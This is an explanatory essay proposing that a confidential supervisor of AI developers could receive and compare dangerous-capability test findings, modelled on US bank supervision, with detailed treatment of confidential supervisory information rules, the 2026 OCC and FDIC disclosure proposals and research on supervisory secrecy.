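# Confidential supervisory information in banking as a model for AI capability findings

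## Bank supervision and AI capability thresholds

Companies that train the most capable AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Sometimes a test finds one, and the developer then has a problem it can't solve alone. Its rivals build similar models and may be only a few months behind, so if it stops work and they carry on, it loses its lead and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. It could warn them, but it has good reasons to keep its evidence private.

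A bank supervisor is a public body with standing access to a bank's internal information and discretion to demand changes. Supervisors have long examined and compared competing banks while keeping their findings from the public and from the other banks. Lawyers call the non-public material that a supervisor creates or obtains in this work confidential supervisory information, or CSI. A supervisor of AI developers might similarly receive one developer's alarming test result and hold every developer to the same requirement, without showing any of them another's results. There is a good deal of evidence about how this arrangement works for banks, but whether it would work for AI is mostly inference.

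### Thresholds and findings

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer should add stronger safeguards or pause. The two main thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

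A capability finding is evidence that a particular model has reached or is near a threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. A model also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announces such a finding. On August 7, the company declared that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment, and had not demonstrated that Astra had the ability. Real findings will often be similarly inconclusive.

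An earlier and milder case involved biological risk. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were nearing the High level for this risk, where the concern is that a model could give a novice real help in making a known biological threat. The next month it released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web by itself and was rated High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

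A developer can slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI did in August 2026 after the Astra finding and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on August 18. But OpenAI decided for itself how long to wait, and its decision did not bind anyone else.

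Rivals can also be very close in capability. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, its main competitor. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that neither company will publish its methods.

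That reticence is understandable, because the evidence behind a finding can reveal trade secrets about how a developer trains and tests its models, and a full account of a dangerous ability may show others how to reproduce it. Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look a lot like a cartel.

### What makes supervision unusual

Bank supervisors go into banks, read records that outsiders don't see, and press managers to change practices they consider dangerous, including practices that no rule forbids. Most regulation, by contrast, consists of writing rules and penalizing firms that break them. Banks are subject to that kind of regulation as well.

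In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who sat on the Federal Reserve's board from 2009 to 2017, describes bank supervision as a function with few parallels in other areas of administrative law. The explanation starts with the difficulty of measuring a bank's chance of failing. The Environmental Protection Agency can measure a factory's chimney emissions and compare them with the legal limit, but nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure that way, so a rule capping that risk at 1% would be impossible to enforce. Regulators use stand-ins instead, mainly minimum levels of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that the bank can sell quickly).

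A bank can comply with a rule that uses a proxy for risk and still take the risk. Tarullo's example is the credit line, a promise to lend a customer money on request. The original international capital rules required banks to hold capital against a line only if it ran for more than a year. Banks therefore wrote many lines that ran for just under a year, which complied with the rule but carried more risk than its drafters had assumed. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators put charges on all committed lines. Tarullo reports accounts of banks now offering lines that are "uncommitted" on paper but come with an informal assurance that the bank will honor them. Banks don't formally report these assurances to regulators, so it takes someone inside the bank to spot them.

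Outside investors can't do this job because a balance sheet shows them how many commercial property loans a bank holds, but not how carefully the bank checked the borrowers. A careless loan may perform well for years until a downturn. A bank can also pour money into a fashionable kind of lending almost at once, whereas a carmaker needs time to switch to a new product.

Like bank supervisors, workplace-safety inspectors go inside the businesses they oversee, but they look for breaches of existing rules. Bank supervisors are distinctive because they also ask whether a bank that complies with every rule is defeating the rules' purpose. Answering that takes judgment, and most of what supervisors tell a bank as a result has no legal force of its own, though banks usually follow it.

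Because supervisors have so much discretion and Congress has never specified how safe they should make banks, it is hard to tell good supervision from bad until a bank collapses. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all failed in the spring of 2023 after mostly complying with the applicable regulations, and nearly everyone put much of the blame on supervision. Tarullo thinks the case for supervision is strong in theory, but he suspects that in practice it is prone to periodic, serious failure even when the officials in charge believe in it. Proposals to copy bank supervision for AI need to address that doubt.

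### Who supervises, and what examiners do

An American bank's supervisor depends largely on who chartered the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking agency and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks, so a large banking group often has more than one federal supervisor.

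The firms vary widely in size. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* (June 2026) lists eight US banking groups of global importance, with $16.7 trillion in combined assets, and 3,316 community banking organizations, with $3.1 trillion. Supervisors monitor the largest banks continuously, with a dedicated team for each, and examine them several times a year. A small bank in good condition may go 18 months between examinations, and the agencies made more banks eligible for that longer interval in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

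Bank examiners evaluate a bank's activities, financial condition and risk management. They may test whether it vets borrowers properly, whether the collateral behind its loans has lost value, or whether its mathematical models understate possible losses. They then summarize their judgment in a rating. The best-known scale is CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each component and give it a composite score.

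Ratings are confidential, but they affect a bank's costs and what it is allowed to do. As Tarullo explains, a bank with a low rating pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its directors or senior managers. A commercial bank also needs a composite rating of 1 or 2, or the equivalent, before it can share a parent company with an investment bank.

### From private letter to public order

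The main tool of supervision is the matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written finding that directs a bank to correct a deficiency. More urgent problems call for a matter requiring *immediate* attention (MRIA). Both go to the bank's management and board of directors, and describe what is wrong and what a corrected state would look like. At the end of 2025 the eight giants had 121 of these findings open, or about 15 each, by the Federal Reserve's count. The practice dates back to at least 1951, when instructions to examiners referred to comments on "Matters Requiring Attention", as quoted in the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). But the OCC did not release its own manual on MRAs until August 2026, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes.

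Suppose examiners find that a bank has put depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. If the holding is modest, they may make a supervisory observation, a suggestion that the bank is free to ignore. If it is large, they can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA). Under the joint OCC and FDIC rule, in force since November 2 according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), they must show that the practice departs from generally accepted standards of prudence. They must also show that, under reasonably foreseeable conditions, it could reasonably be expected to do material harm to the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Harm that has already happened also meets this second requirement, and examiners can also issue an MRA for certain violations of banking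 law.

The bank must then act. If it is slow to do so, supervisors can lower its rating or delay something it wants, such as approval for a merger. Tarullo observes that banks address supervisors' complaints much more diligently when a merger is pending.

Supervisors can go further and take formal enforcement action by issuing a cease-and-desist order, imposing a fine or, in the extreme case, ending the bank's deposit insurance. The matter then becomes public, since RegAlert's *Policy Statement on Interagency Notification of Formal Enforcement Actions* notes that the agencies post formal actions on their websites. The legal bar is also higher. To issue an order based on an "unsafe or unsound practice", the OCC and FDIC must find that material harm is *likely*, not merely that one could reasonably expect it. A bank's failure to fix an MRA is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so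 an MRA gets much of its force from what supervisors might do next.

For its first century, the OCC could do little to a reckless national bank short of closing it. The FDIC could only withdraw a bank's deposit insurance, which had nearly the same effect. Both measures were often too drastic to use. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and extended the power to fine in 1978, which gave supervisors options between sending a stern letter and closing the bank.

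The Federal Reserve did not join the new rule, but its guidance contains comparable standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) instructed Federal Reserve staff in April to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) on safety grounds only for a "significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. The Federal Reserve replaced that memo with a newer version in September. It has also been reviewing its open MRAs, and has closed some that didn't meet the new standard or downgraded them to observations. The severity threshold for issuing an MRA is a policy choice that new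 leadership can change.

All of these tests concern harm to the bank or to the insurance fund. Some commenters wanted the OCC and FDIC to count damage to the wider financial system, but the agencies replied that systemic risk was a separate matter. An AI supervisor could hardly use these tests unchanged, because a model that can attack computer networks mainly endangers people outside the company that built it.

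### The model applied to AI developers

In the first of three steps the proposal takes from banking, each developer reports its capability findings to a supervisor and not to its competitors. A company might well hesitate to report bad news about itself, but banking suggests a possible incentive. Under the April memo by Guynn and Williams, a bank that discovers its own deficiency and promptly starts a reasonable repair will normally get a nonbinding observation instead of a matter requiring attention (MRA).

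The supervisor then compares the developers in confidence. If one reports that its new model may have crossed a cyber threshold, the supervisor asks the others for results on similar tests and works out which of them are also at or near the threshold. Bank examiners do something like this in a horizontal review, which covers one subject at several banks. Disclosure rules stop them from passing one bank's information to another.

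Finally, the supervisor tells each developer only what it must do. An MRA addresses a single bank's own shortcomings, so this step needs a common requirement, which the supervisor imposes on every firm in a group at the same time. For instance, it might instruct every developer to cut its test environments off from the internet and tighten security around its most capable models before training them further. The developer that made the report would know why, but the others would not receive the test results, the method behind them or the name of the company that reported them.

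## What confidential supervisory information is and who may disclose it

Each federal banking agency has its own rule on who may see what its examiners learn. The Federal Reserve's rule, Part 261, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020). It defines confidential supervisory information (CSI) in detail and lists who may pass it to whom.

### What counts as CSI

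The definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI) builds on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Exemption 8 of FOIA allows agencies to withhold bank examination material, and CSI is nonpublic information that falls under this exemption. It includes whatever the Federal Reserve creates or obtains to further its supervisory, investigatory or enforcement activities, along with any information "derived from or related to" it. Examples include examination reports, supervisory assessments, letters between examiners and a bank, a bank's rating, and matters requiring attention (MRAs).

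The definition of CSI covers any portion of a document that contains or would reveal CSI, whoever holds the document and even if it didn't come from the Federal Reserve. If a bank's secretary summarizes an MRA in the minutes of a board meeting, that part of the minutes is CSI. The same rule applies to a consultant's slides or another agency's files.

The definition excludes final enforcement orders and other documents that the law requires the agency to publish. It also excludes documents that a bank prepares for its own business purposes, provided that they are in the bank's possession and contain no CSI. The Federal Reserve's copies of those documents are still CSI. The OCC (2026), which has proposed a similar exclusion, gives the example of a business plan. The plan on the bank's own computers is an ordinary business document, but if the bank sends a copy to its examiners as part of their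 supervision, the copy in their files is CSI.

Documents that a bank writes in response to its examiners are harder to classify. Suppose examiners criticize a bank's bond holdings, and its treasurer then drafts a new investment policy that never mentions the examiners. When the Federal Reserve Board (2020) adopted the current rule, a commenter asked it to clarify how the definition applied to such "business as usual" documents. The Board declined and left each bank to settle the question with its supervisors case by case. The OCC's proposed exclusion would not cover documents that a bank prepares for a banking agency in response to supervision. In *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the law firm Simpson Thacher doubts that the exclusion will settle much when a bank's internal documents discuss compliance problems.

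If an AI supervisor adopted the same definition, whether a developer's test results were confidential would depend on why the developer ran the tests. Results from tests it ran for its own purposes would remain its own, and it could publish them or warn its rivals. Results it produced at the supervisor's request would probably be confidential, as would the supervisor's opinion of them.

### Who may receive it

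Section 261.4 of Part 261 bars Federal Reserve officers, employees and agents from disclosing nonpublic information to outsiders without authorization. Section 261.20 extends the ban to everyone else by making CSI the property of the Board, even when it is in the files of the bank it concerns. Unless the rule provides otherwise, anyone who holds CSI needs written permission from the Board's General Counsel to disclose it. The section also forbids using CSI without authorization. Some commenters objected to that after the Board proposed the rule in 2019, but the Board wanted to cover people who exploit CSI for personal gain.

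A bank has to act on its examiners' findings, so section 261.21 lets it share them with the people who help it do so. It may give CSI to its own directors, officers and employees, and to those of its affiliates (companies under common control with it), when this is "necessary or appropriate for business purposes". It may also share CSI with its outside lawyers and auditors when their work requires it. Consultants and technology companies can receive CSI if they need it for their work, have a written contract with the bank, and agree in writing to keep the information confidential and use it only for that work. The bank must keep a record of what it discloses to them. The section does not include competitors, ordinary investors or prospective merger partners among the permitted recipients.

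Supervisors can share CSI more freely with one another. Under section 261.22, the Federal Reserve may give it to the OCC, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state banking agencies for any legitimate supervisory purpose, whether or not they ask for it. But a bank needs the agreement of its contact at the Federal Reserve before it gives one of those agencies CSI, including any in its own board minutes. Most other government bodies must apply in writing, state the legal purpose, explain why they can't get the information elsewhere and promise not to pass it on.

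For foreign bank supervisors, Part 261 refers to a separate rule, 12 CFR 211.27. That rule lets the Board share supervisory information with them if it decides that sharing is appropriate for bank supervision and will not prejudice US interests. To the extent necessary, the Board must first get the foreign supervisor to agree to keep the information confidential as far as the law allows. For example, if examiners found serious weaknesses in the New York branch of a German bank, the Board could tell the bank's home supervisors.

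Under section 261.23, anyone else must show a "substantial need" for the information that outweighs the need for confidentiality. The General Counsel must also find that disclosure is consistent with the Board's supervisory responsibilities and policies. Someone who wants CSI for a lawsuit has to describe it narrowly, explain its relevance and show that no other source would do. They must also commit to getting a protective order, in which the court limits who can see the evidence.

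### What a supervisor may tell a bank about its rivals

Section 261.21(a) allows the Federal Reserve to give a bank confidential supervisory information (CSI) about that bank. Without this permission, examiners could not deliver a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA). The rule does not similarly allow the Federal Reserve to give a bank CSI about a competitor. After comparing ten banks, examiners can therefore tell the weakest one what it must fix, but they can't routinely show it the other nine banks' files. The last step of the proposal for AI would rely on the same restriction.

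The Board can make exceptions, though. Section 261.20(c) preserves its authority to disclose CSI in ways the rule does not list, and a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 326, lets it disclose examination material to any person it "determines to be proper". A commenter on the 2019 proposal asked the Board to promise to use this discretion only when secrecy would be manifestly contrary to the public interest. The Board refused because the promise would have narrowed the power Congress gave it. A bank's protection against the Board showing its file to a rival therefore depends heavily on the Board's judgment. An AI developer might want firmer protection before reporting a dangerous result, such as a statute barring disclosure to competitors.

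The Federal Reserve Board has also refused to let banks exchange supervisory findings. A few commenters on the 2019 proposal wanted banks in the same horizontal review to be allowed to compare what examiners had told them, so that all could improve. The Board answered that competitors could misuse market-sensitive information. It added that examiners tailor their feedback to each bank's activities and risks, so one bank might misapply advice meant for another. It preferred to publish general themes from its examinations.

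### Trade secrets and classified information

Some CSI is also a trade secret. A company owns its trade secrets and can reveal them whenever it likes, but a bank can't reveal its rating, even an excellent one, because the rating belongs to its supervisor. FOIA also treats trade secrets separately from CSI, under Exemption 4, which lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A bank's formula for scoring borrowers could meet that test and also be CSI once a copy was in the examiners' files.

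Information is classified when officials have designated it secret under an executive order, in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. FOIA exempts it separately, under Exemption 1. Examination reports are not ordinarily classified, and a bank director doesn't need a security clearance to read one. Evidence that an AI model can break into military networks might well be classified. The supervisor could then have trouble discussing it even with the developer's own engineers, and a rule modeled on Part 261 would not solve that problem.

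### Exemption 8 and the bank examination privilege

Exemption 8 applies to any matter "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that an agency uses to supervise financial institutions. Courts have read those words broadly since *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978). In that case, a consumer group wanted OCC records on whether banks were obeying the law on disclosing the cost of loans, and argued that the exemption was meant for information about a bank's financial health. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. disagreed and let the OCC withhold the records. In *Williams & Connolly v. OCC* (2014), a trial court in the same city wrote, in a passage the OCC quotes, that the exemption "casts a wide net of non-disclosure". According to the OCC, courts have found that the exemption is meant to prevent bank runs and to protect the relationship between banks and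 their supervisors.

FOIA exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but generally don't require it to. Under Part 261 the Board refuses a FOIA request only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. Exemption 8 is limited to agencies that oversee financial institutions, so an AI supervisor would have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, unless Congress gave it an equivalent.

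In a lawsuit, a judge can order a party to hand over relevant documents, including some that FOIA would let an agency withhold from the public. The bank examination privilege lets a bank supervisor resist such an order. In the leading case, *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the privilege covers a supervisor's opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses to them, but not purely factual material. A judge can still override the privilege after weighing how relevant the evidence is, whether other evidence is available, how serious the case is, what role the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future.

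CSI is therefore broader than the privilege. A table of overdue loans in an examination report is CSI, so the bank may not give it to a journalist, but a court can order its release if the table is purely factual. The privilege belongs to the agency, and the bank can't waive it.

Another appeals court limited an agency's power to enforce secrecy by regulation. In *In re Bankers Trust* (1995), Procter & Gamble was suing its bank over losses on complex financial contracts and sought documents about the bank's dealings with the Federal Reserve. The bank argued that the Federal Reserve's rules forbade it to produce them. The court held that Congress had not empowered the Federal Reserve to direct anyone to disobey a court order, though the agency could still claim the privilege. Today, a bank that receives a subpoena for CSI must tell the Board's General Counsel and decline to comply, unless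 the Board gives permission or a federal court orders disclosure after the Board has had a chance to object.

### Rivals, investors and merger partners

Suppose examiners give a bank an MRA about its long-term bonds, and the bank wants to warn a competitor. The bank can describe its own losses or share its own calculations, subject to competition law. But it needs the General Counsel's permission to reveal that it received an MRA or to paraphrase what the examiners wrote. Permission seems unlikely, given that the Board has refused to let banks compare findings after horizontal reviews.

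A bank cannot tell investors its rating either. This can be hard to reconcile with securities law, which requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about important matters. In 2019, one commenter asked the Board to allow disclosure whenever a bank decided that securities law required it. The Board replied in its 2020 rule that the banking agencies should address the matter consistently. In 2026, the OCC acknowledged an "inherent tension" between the two sets of rules and asked for suggestions. In the meantime, a bank can report the underlying facts, such as a loss on its bonds, but not what the examiners thought of them.

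A merger partner has a stronger claim to the information, since it may be about to take on the bank's problems, but the Board also turned down an exception for mergers in 2020. The OCC has historically allowed disclosure in certain deals involving troubled banks, but its ordinary rule has no specific provision for merger partners. The agency now says that buyers' need for the information gives banks an incentive to get around the restrictions.

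### The 2026 proposals

Two of the three federal banking agencies moved to relax their rules in the summer of 2026. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), published in June, would be the agency's first major revision in about 30 years. Under the existing rule, a bank needs the FDIC's approval for almost every disclosure outside its own staff, and the agency found that it routinely approved many of these requests. The OCC, which received 102 requests concerning CSI in 2025, followed in August. It believes its current rules give too much weight to confidentiality and too little to banks' business needs and to public accountability.

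The FDIC and OCC both stopped taking comments on October 5, after the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) extended that agency's deadline from August 31. Their existing rules apply until they adopt new ones. The Federal Reserve had not proposed a change by August 19, when Simpson Thacher described one as possible. Even if the FDIC and OCC adopt their proposals as written, the three agencies' rules will still differ materially, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

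The table shows whom a bank could tell without first asking the agency. "With an agreement" means the recipient must sign a confidentiality agreement that meets the agency's standards.

| Recipient | Federal Reserve (current rule) | FDIC (proposed) | OCC (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Yes | With an agreement | With an agreement, if incorporated in the US |
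| Other service providers | With written confidentiality terms | With an agreement | With an agreement, if incorporated in the US |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | No | After a job offer, with an agreement | One at a time for each post, with an agreement and the board's approval |
| Majority shareholders | No general permission | With an agreement | Under consideration |
| Possible merger partners | No | Up to three in five years, with an agreement | Up to three per deal, with an agreement |
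| Trade associations and other nonprofits | No | Under consideration | For limited purposes, with an agreement |

The FDIC would also require the disclosure to be necessary or appropriate for the bank's business, and the OCC would require it to be necessary or appropriate for "the efficacy of the supervision process".

Under both proposals, a confidentiality agreement would have to be in writing and subject to American law. The recipient would have to use the information only for the stated purpose, pass it to nobody else, and limit access to staff with a business need to know. The agency could sue to enforce the agreement without being a party to it. The OCC would also require the recipient to return or destroy the information afterward, and both sides would have to report any breach to the OCC. Service providers would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing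 the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects that condition to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors.

Under the merger provisions, an agency could release CSI to a potential competitor and still try to control what happens to it. The OCC would allow disclosure only during good-faith negotiations and only to help the other side investigate the deal. The recipient would have to waive any legal claim against the OCC over the information and acknowledge that examiners did not write it to help buyers. The parties could not mention CSI in their contracts, because a buyer might otherwise make the deal conditional on a better rating, which would put pressure on the examiners. The FDIC's limit of three possible partners in five years would not apply once a bank had signed a merger agreement.

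Only the OCC would drop its references to criminal penalties. Its current rule suggests that people who disclose its information without permission may be prosecuted under 18 U.S.C. 641, a law against stealing government property. The Federal Reserve Board defended the use of that law in 2020, though it said that accidental leaks would not be crimes. Among other cases, it cited *United States v. Blaszczak*, in which an appeals court had upheld convictions over leaks from the agency that runs Medicare. The same court reversed itself in 2022. By then the Justice Department's position was that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value in the government's hands. The OCC could still refer a leak to prosecutors in extraordinary circumstances, and its civil enforcement powers would not change.

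Both agencies would relax secrecy for records at least 25 years old. The OCC would release them in response to a FOIA request unless an exemption applied and there was also good cause for secrecy, such as personal data in the file. The FDIC would let banks disclose information of that age unless it told them otherwise, subject to privacy and trade-secret law. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved have moved on and competitors would learn little about the bank as it is today. Part 261 sets no such time limit for CSI. Some AI findings might never become safe to publish, since instructions for making a pathogen could be just as dangerous after 25 years.

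### Pooling findings and sharing them with rivals

The OCC would also let banks pool their supervisory findings through a nonprofit organization. A trade association might collect the MRAs that examiners had sent to forty banks, remove the names, and publish the number that concerned computer security. It could also cite them as evidence that examiners were treating its members inconsistently. Each bank would need a written agreement with the association specifying what the bank would hand over, and the collection could last no more than three months. The association could not pass on the original, identifiable material without the OCC's permission.

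The FDIC has not proposed such an exception, but it asked whether it should, and how it could avoid antitrust problems and keep readers from working out which bank was which. Keeping identities hidden would be much harder in AI, because removing the names from findings about five or six leading developers would hide very little.

Each agency can authorize disclosure only of its own information. CSBS, which represents state banking regulators, told the FDIC that a bank might mistake a state agency's CSI for the FDIC's and disclose it by accident. AI developers that answered to supervisors in several countries could face similar confusion. Separately, less than a month before the OCC's proposal, the OCC and other banking agencies announced a "coordinated approach" to storing and transmitting sensitive examination data, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

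The OCC is considering whether to let banks share CSI directly with one another, which the Federal Reserve refused to allow in 2020. The sharing would have to serve a purpose such as spreading good practice or holding the government accountable. The receiving bank might have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the disclosing bank might have 15 days to send the OCC a copy of what it shared. But the OCC worries that banks would pressure each other into disclosing their findings, and that this would make them less candid with their examiners.

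## Whether secrecy makes supervision work better

The OCC's worry about candor is part of a long-standing defense of secrecy in bank supervision. Supporters of secrecy say that banks tell examiners more when the findings stay private, and that publishing a finding could start a run on a sound bank. They also say that examiners write more frankly when outsiders won't read their reports, and that banks fix problems faster in private. Economists have some evidence on each claim, but most of it is indirect because American supervisors still keep routine examination reports secret, so nobody can compare them with published ones.

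### Candor

Examiners can ask for any file in a bank, but they can't read them all, so they depend on managers to point out problems. Prescott (2008) argued in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* that publishing what examiners learn would make that information harder for them to get. Prescott and Slivinski (2009) explained the reasoning to a general audience in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*.

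A bank's managers might suspect that many of its office-building loans will go bad. If they tell the examiners, they will have to deal with the examiners' demands. If the examiners then publish what they heard, the bank must also deal with depositors who leave and investors who sell. A healthy bank has little to fear from publication, but a weak one may keep quiet, and examiners most need to hear from weak banks. The supervisor then either works with worse information or spends more to get it.

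Letting each bank choose whether to publish its rating doesn't avoid the problem. Banks with a 1 would publish at once, and investors would assume that every silent bank had a 2 or worse. Banks with a 2 would then publish to avoid being mistaken for a 3, and so on down the scale until only the weakest banks stayed silent, and their silence would reveal their low ratings. Prescott concludes that voluntary disclosure is effectively compulsory, which is why the rules stop a bank from advertising even an excellent rating. The same logic supports the OCC's fear that banks allowed to swap findings would soon feel obliged to do so.

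This argument is theoretical and doesn't show how much banks would hold back. They already have reasons to be guarded with a supervisor that can lower their rating, regardless of who else finds out. *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, an article in Banking Perspectives, reports that examiners feel strongly that they need candid conversations with a bank's managers, but it finds surprisingly little basis in federal law for many of the secrecy traditions. The Comptroller of the Currency may disclose a national bank's examination if the bank's response to it is unsatisfactory.

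Prescott and Slivinski also mention the opposing argument that supervisors required to publish bad news may feel forced to act on it early, which would limit the deposit insurer's losses.

### What changed when enforcement orders became public

Before 1989, supervisors generally kept even their formal enforcement orders secret. The FDIC proposed publishing them in 1985, the year after the failure of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, cost it $1.1 billion. Banks warned that publication could cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the proposal, and it stalled. Congress required supervisors to publish the orders in August 1989, during a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgages.

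*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares how supervisors behaved before and after the change. Supervisors issue a termination notice when they lift an order, so Kleymenova and Tomy used notices published after 1989 to find banks whose orders dated from the secret years. An earlier draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), acknowledges that this method misses every order that began and ended before the change. They therefore went back only four years, since an order typically takes two to four years to resolve. They later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives.

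Once their orders were public, supervisors issued more of them, stepped in sooner, and relied more on signals that outsiders could see, such as bad loans. While orders were secret, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans and similar assets was 1.48 times as likely to receive one as a bank at the 25th percentile, and after 1989 it was 1.75 times as likely. These figures come from a July 2020 version of the study, as summarized by Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy worked.

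Publicity may not explain all of this, because supervisors in 1989 were also dealing with the savings and loan crisis. Kleymenova and Tomy checked for effects of the crisis and of competition from savings institutions, and their results held up. They also compared counties by the number of newspapers per person. In counties with more newspapers, supervisors were 40% more likely to issue an order than when orders were secret, and they intervened 31% faster. The crisis alone would not obviously produce that pattern, though counties with more newspapers may also differ in other ways.

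The study can't show whether disclosure makes banks less candid with supervisors. The 1989 law made public the orders issued at the end of the process but left examination reports, ratings and matters requiring attention (MRAs) secret. Supervisors may have relied more on bad loans because banks had begun to tell them less, or because they preferred to act on problems that the public could see. The second possibility fits the explanation Kleymenova and Tomy favor, that supervisors were protecting their reputations.

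### Runs on sound banks

A bank lends out most of the money its depositors can withdraw at any time. If enough of them withdraw at once, even a bank with good loans may have to sell assets at a loss, and the losses can ruin it. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw early if others seem likely to, and public criticism from a supervisor could start a run.

Depositors reacted to the orders published after 1989. In the 2019 draft, total deposits at the banks concerned were 3.2% to 7% lower than they would have been under secrecy. Uninsured deposits, whose owners stand to lose money if the bank fails, fell substantially, and Kleymenova and Tomy found a larger effect when newspapers covered the order. The money stayed in the banking system, however. Kleymenova and Tomy's *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* found that it went mainly to neighboring banks in the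 same and surrounding counties, and that deposits returned in the years after the order ended.

In the 2020 version of the study, banks under public orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks that had received secret ones, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, even though a bank can usually survive losing 7% of its deposits.

Few of these banks were sound to begin with, since supervisors issue formal orders as a last resort. Some might have recovered if depositors had never heard about the order, but others would have failed anyway, perhaps at greater cost to the FDIC if they had stayed open longer. The study therefore gives good evidence that publicity hurts weak banks, but little evidence about whether a published MRA would bring down a healthy one. Depositors can also move their money much faster today than in the 1990s, as the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank showed.

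Some critics of secrecy want depositors and investors to be able to react to examiners' findings. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues for publishing specific aspects of ratings, because secrecy keeps investors from pricing a bank's risks correctly. Thomas Hoenig, while vice chairman of the FDIC, similarly suggested that large banks disclose examiners' significant findings along with the banks' own explanations and plans, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

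Secrecy hides a lot from investors. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024) reports that in June 2023 the Federal Reserve had 221 open findings at 18 large banks, not counting the eight giants, up from 157 a year earlier. About half of the 18 lacked a satisfactory rating.

Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has proposed a compromise in which supervisors would publish their findings after six months. Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) points out that the delay helps only if the bank has fixed the problem by then. Otherwise, a candid account could still frighten depositors. People who knew the unpublished findings would also have six months to trade on them.

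### How frankly examiners write

Publication made supervisors' writing worse. In the 2020 version of Kleymenova and Tomy's study, enforcement orders grew 46% longer after 1989 and contained more boilerplate. By a standard readability measure, a reader needed another 5.5 years of education to understand them. Examiners would probably become more guarded in their ordinary findings too if they expected investors and lawyers to read them.

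But the supervisors who wrote duller orders also acted sooner and more often, which matters more to a bank's safety than how well the orders are written. Secrecy can also protect poor reasoning. Open Banker, an online publication about banking policy, complains that supervisors "almost never have to show their work", because the analysis behind their decisions is confidential. A bank's managers read that analysis, but they may be reluctant to challenge the people who rate them.

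### Fixing problems in private

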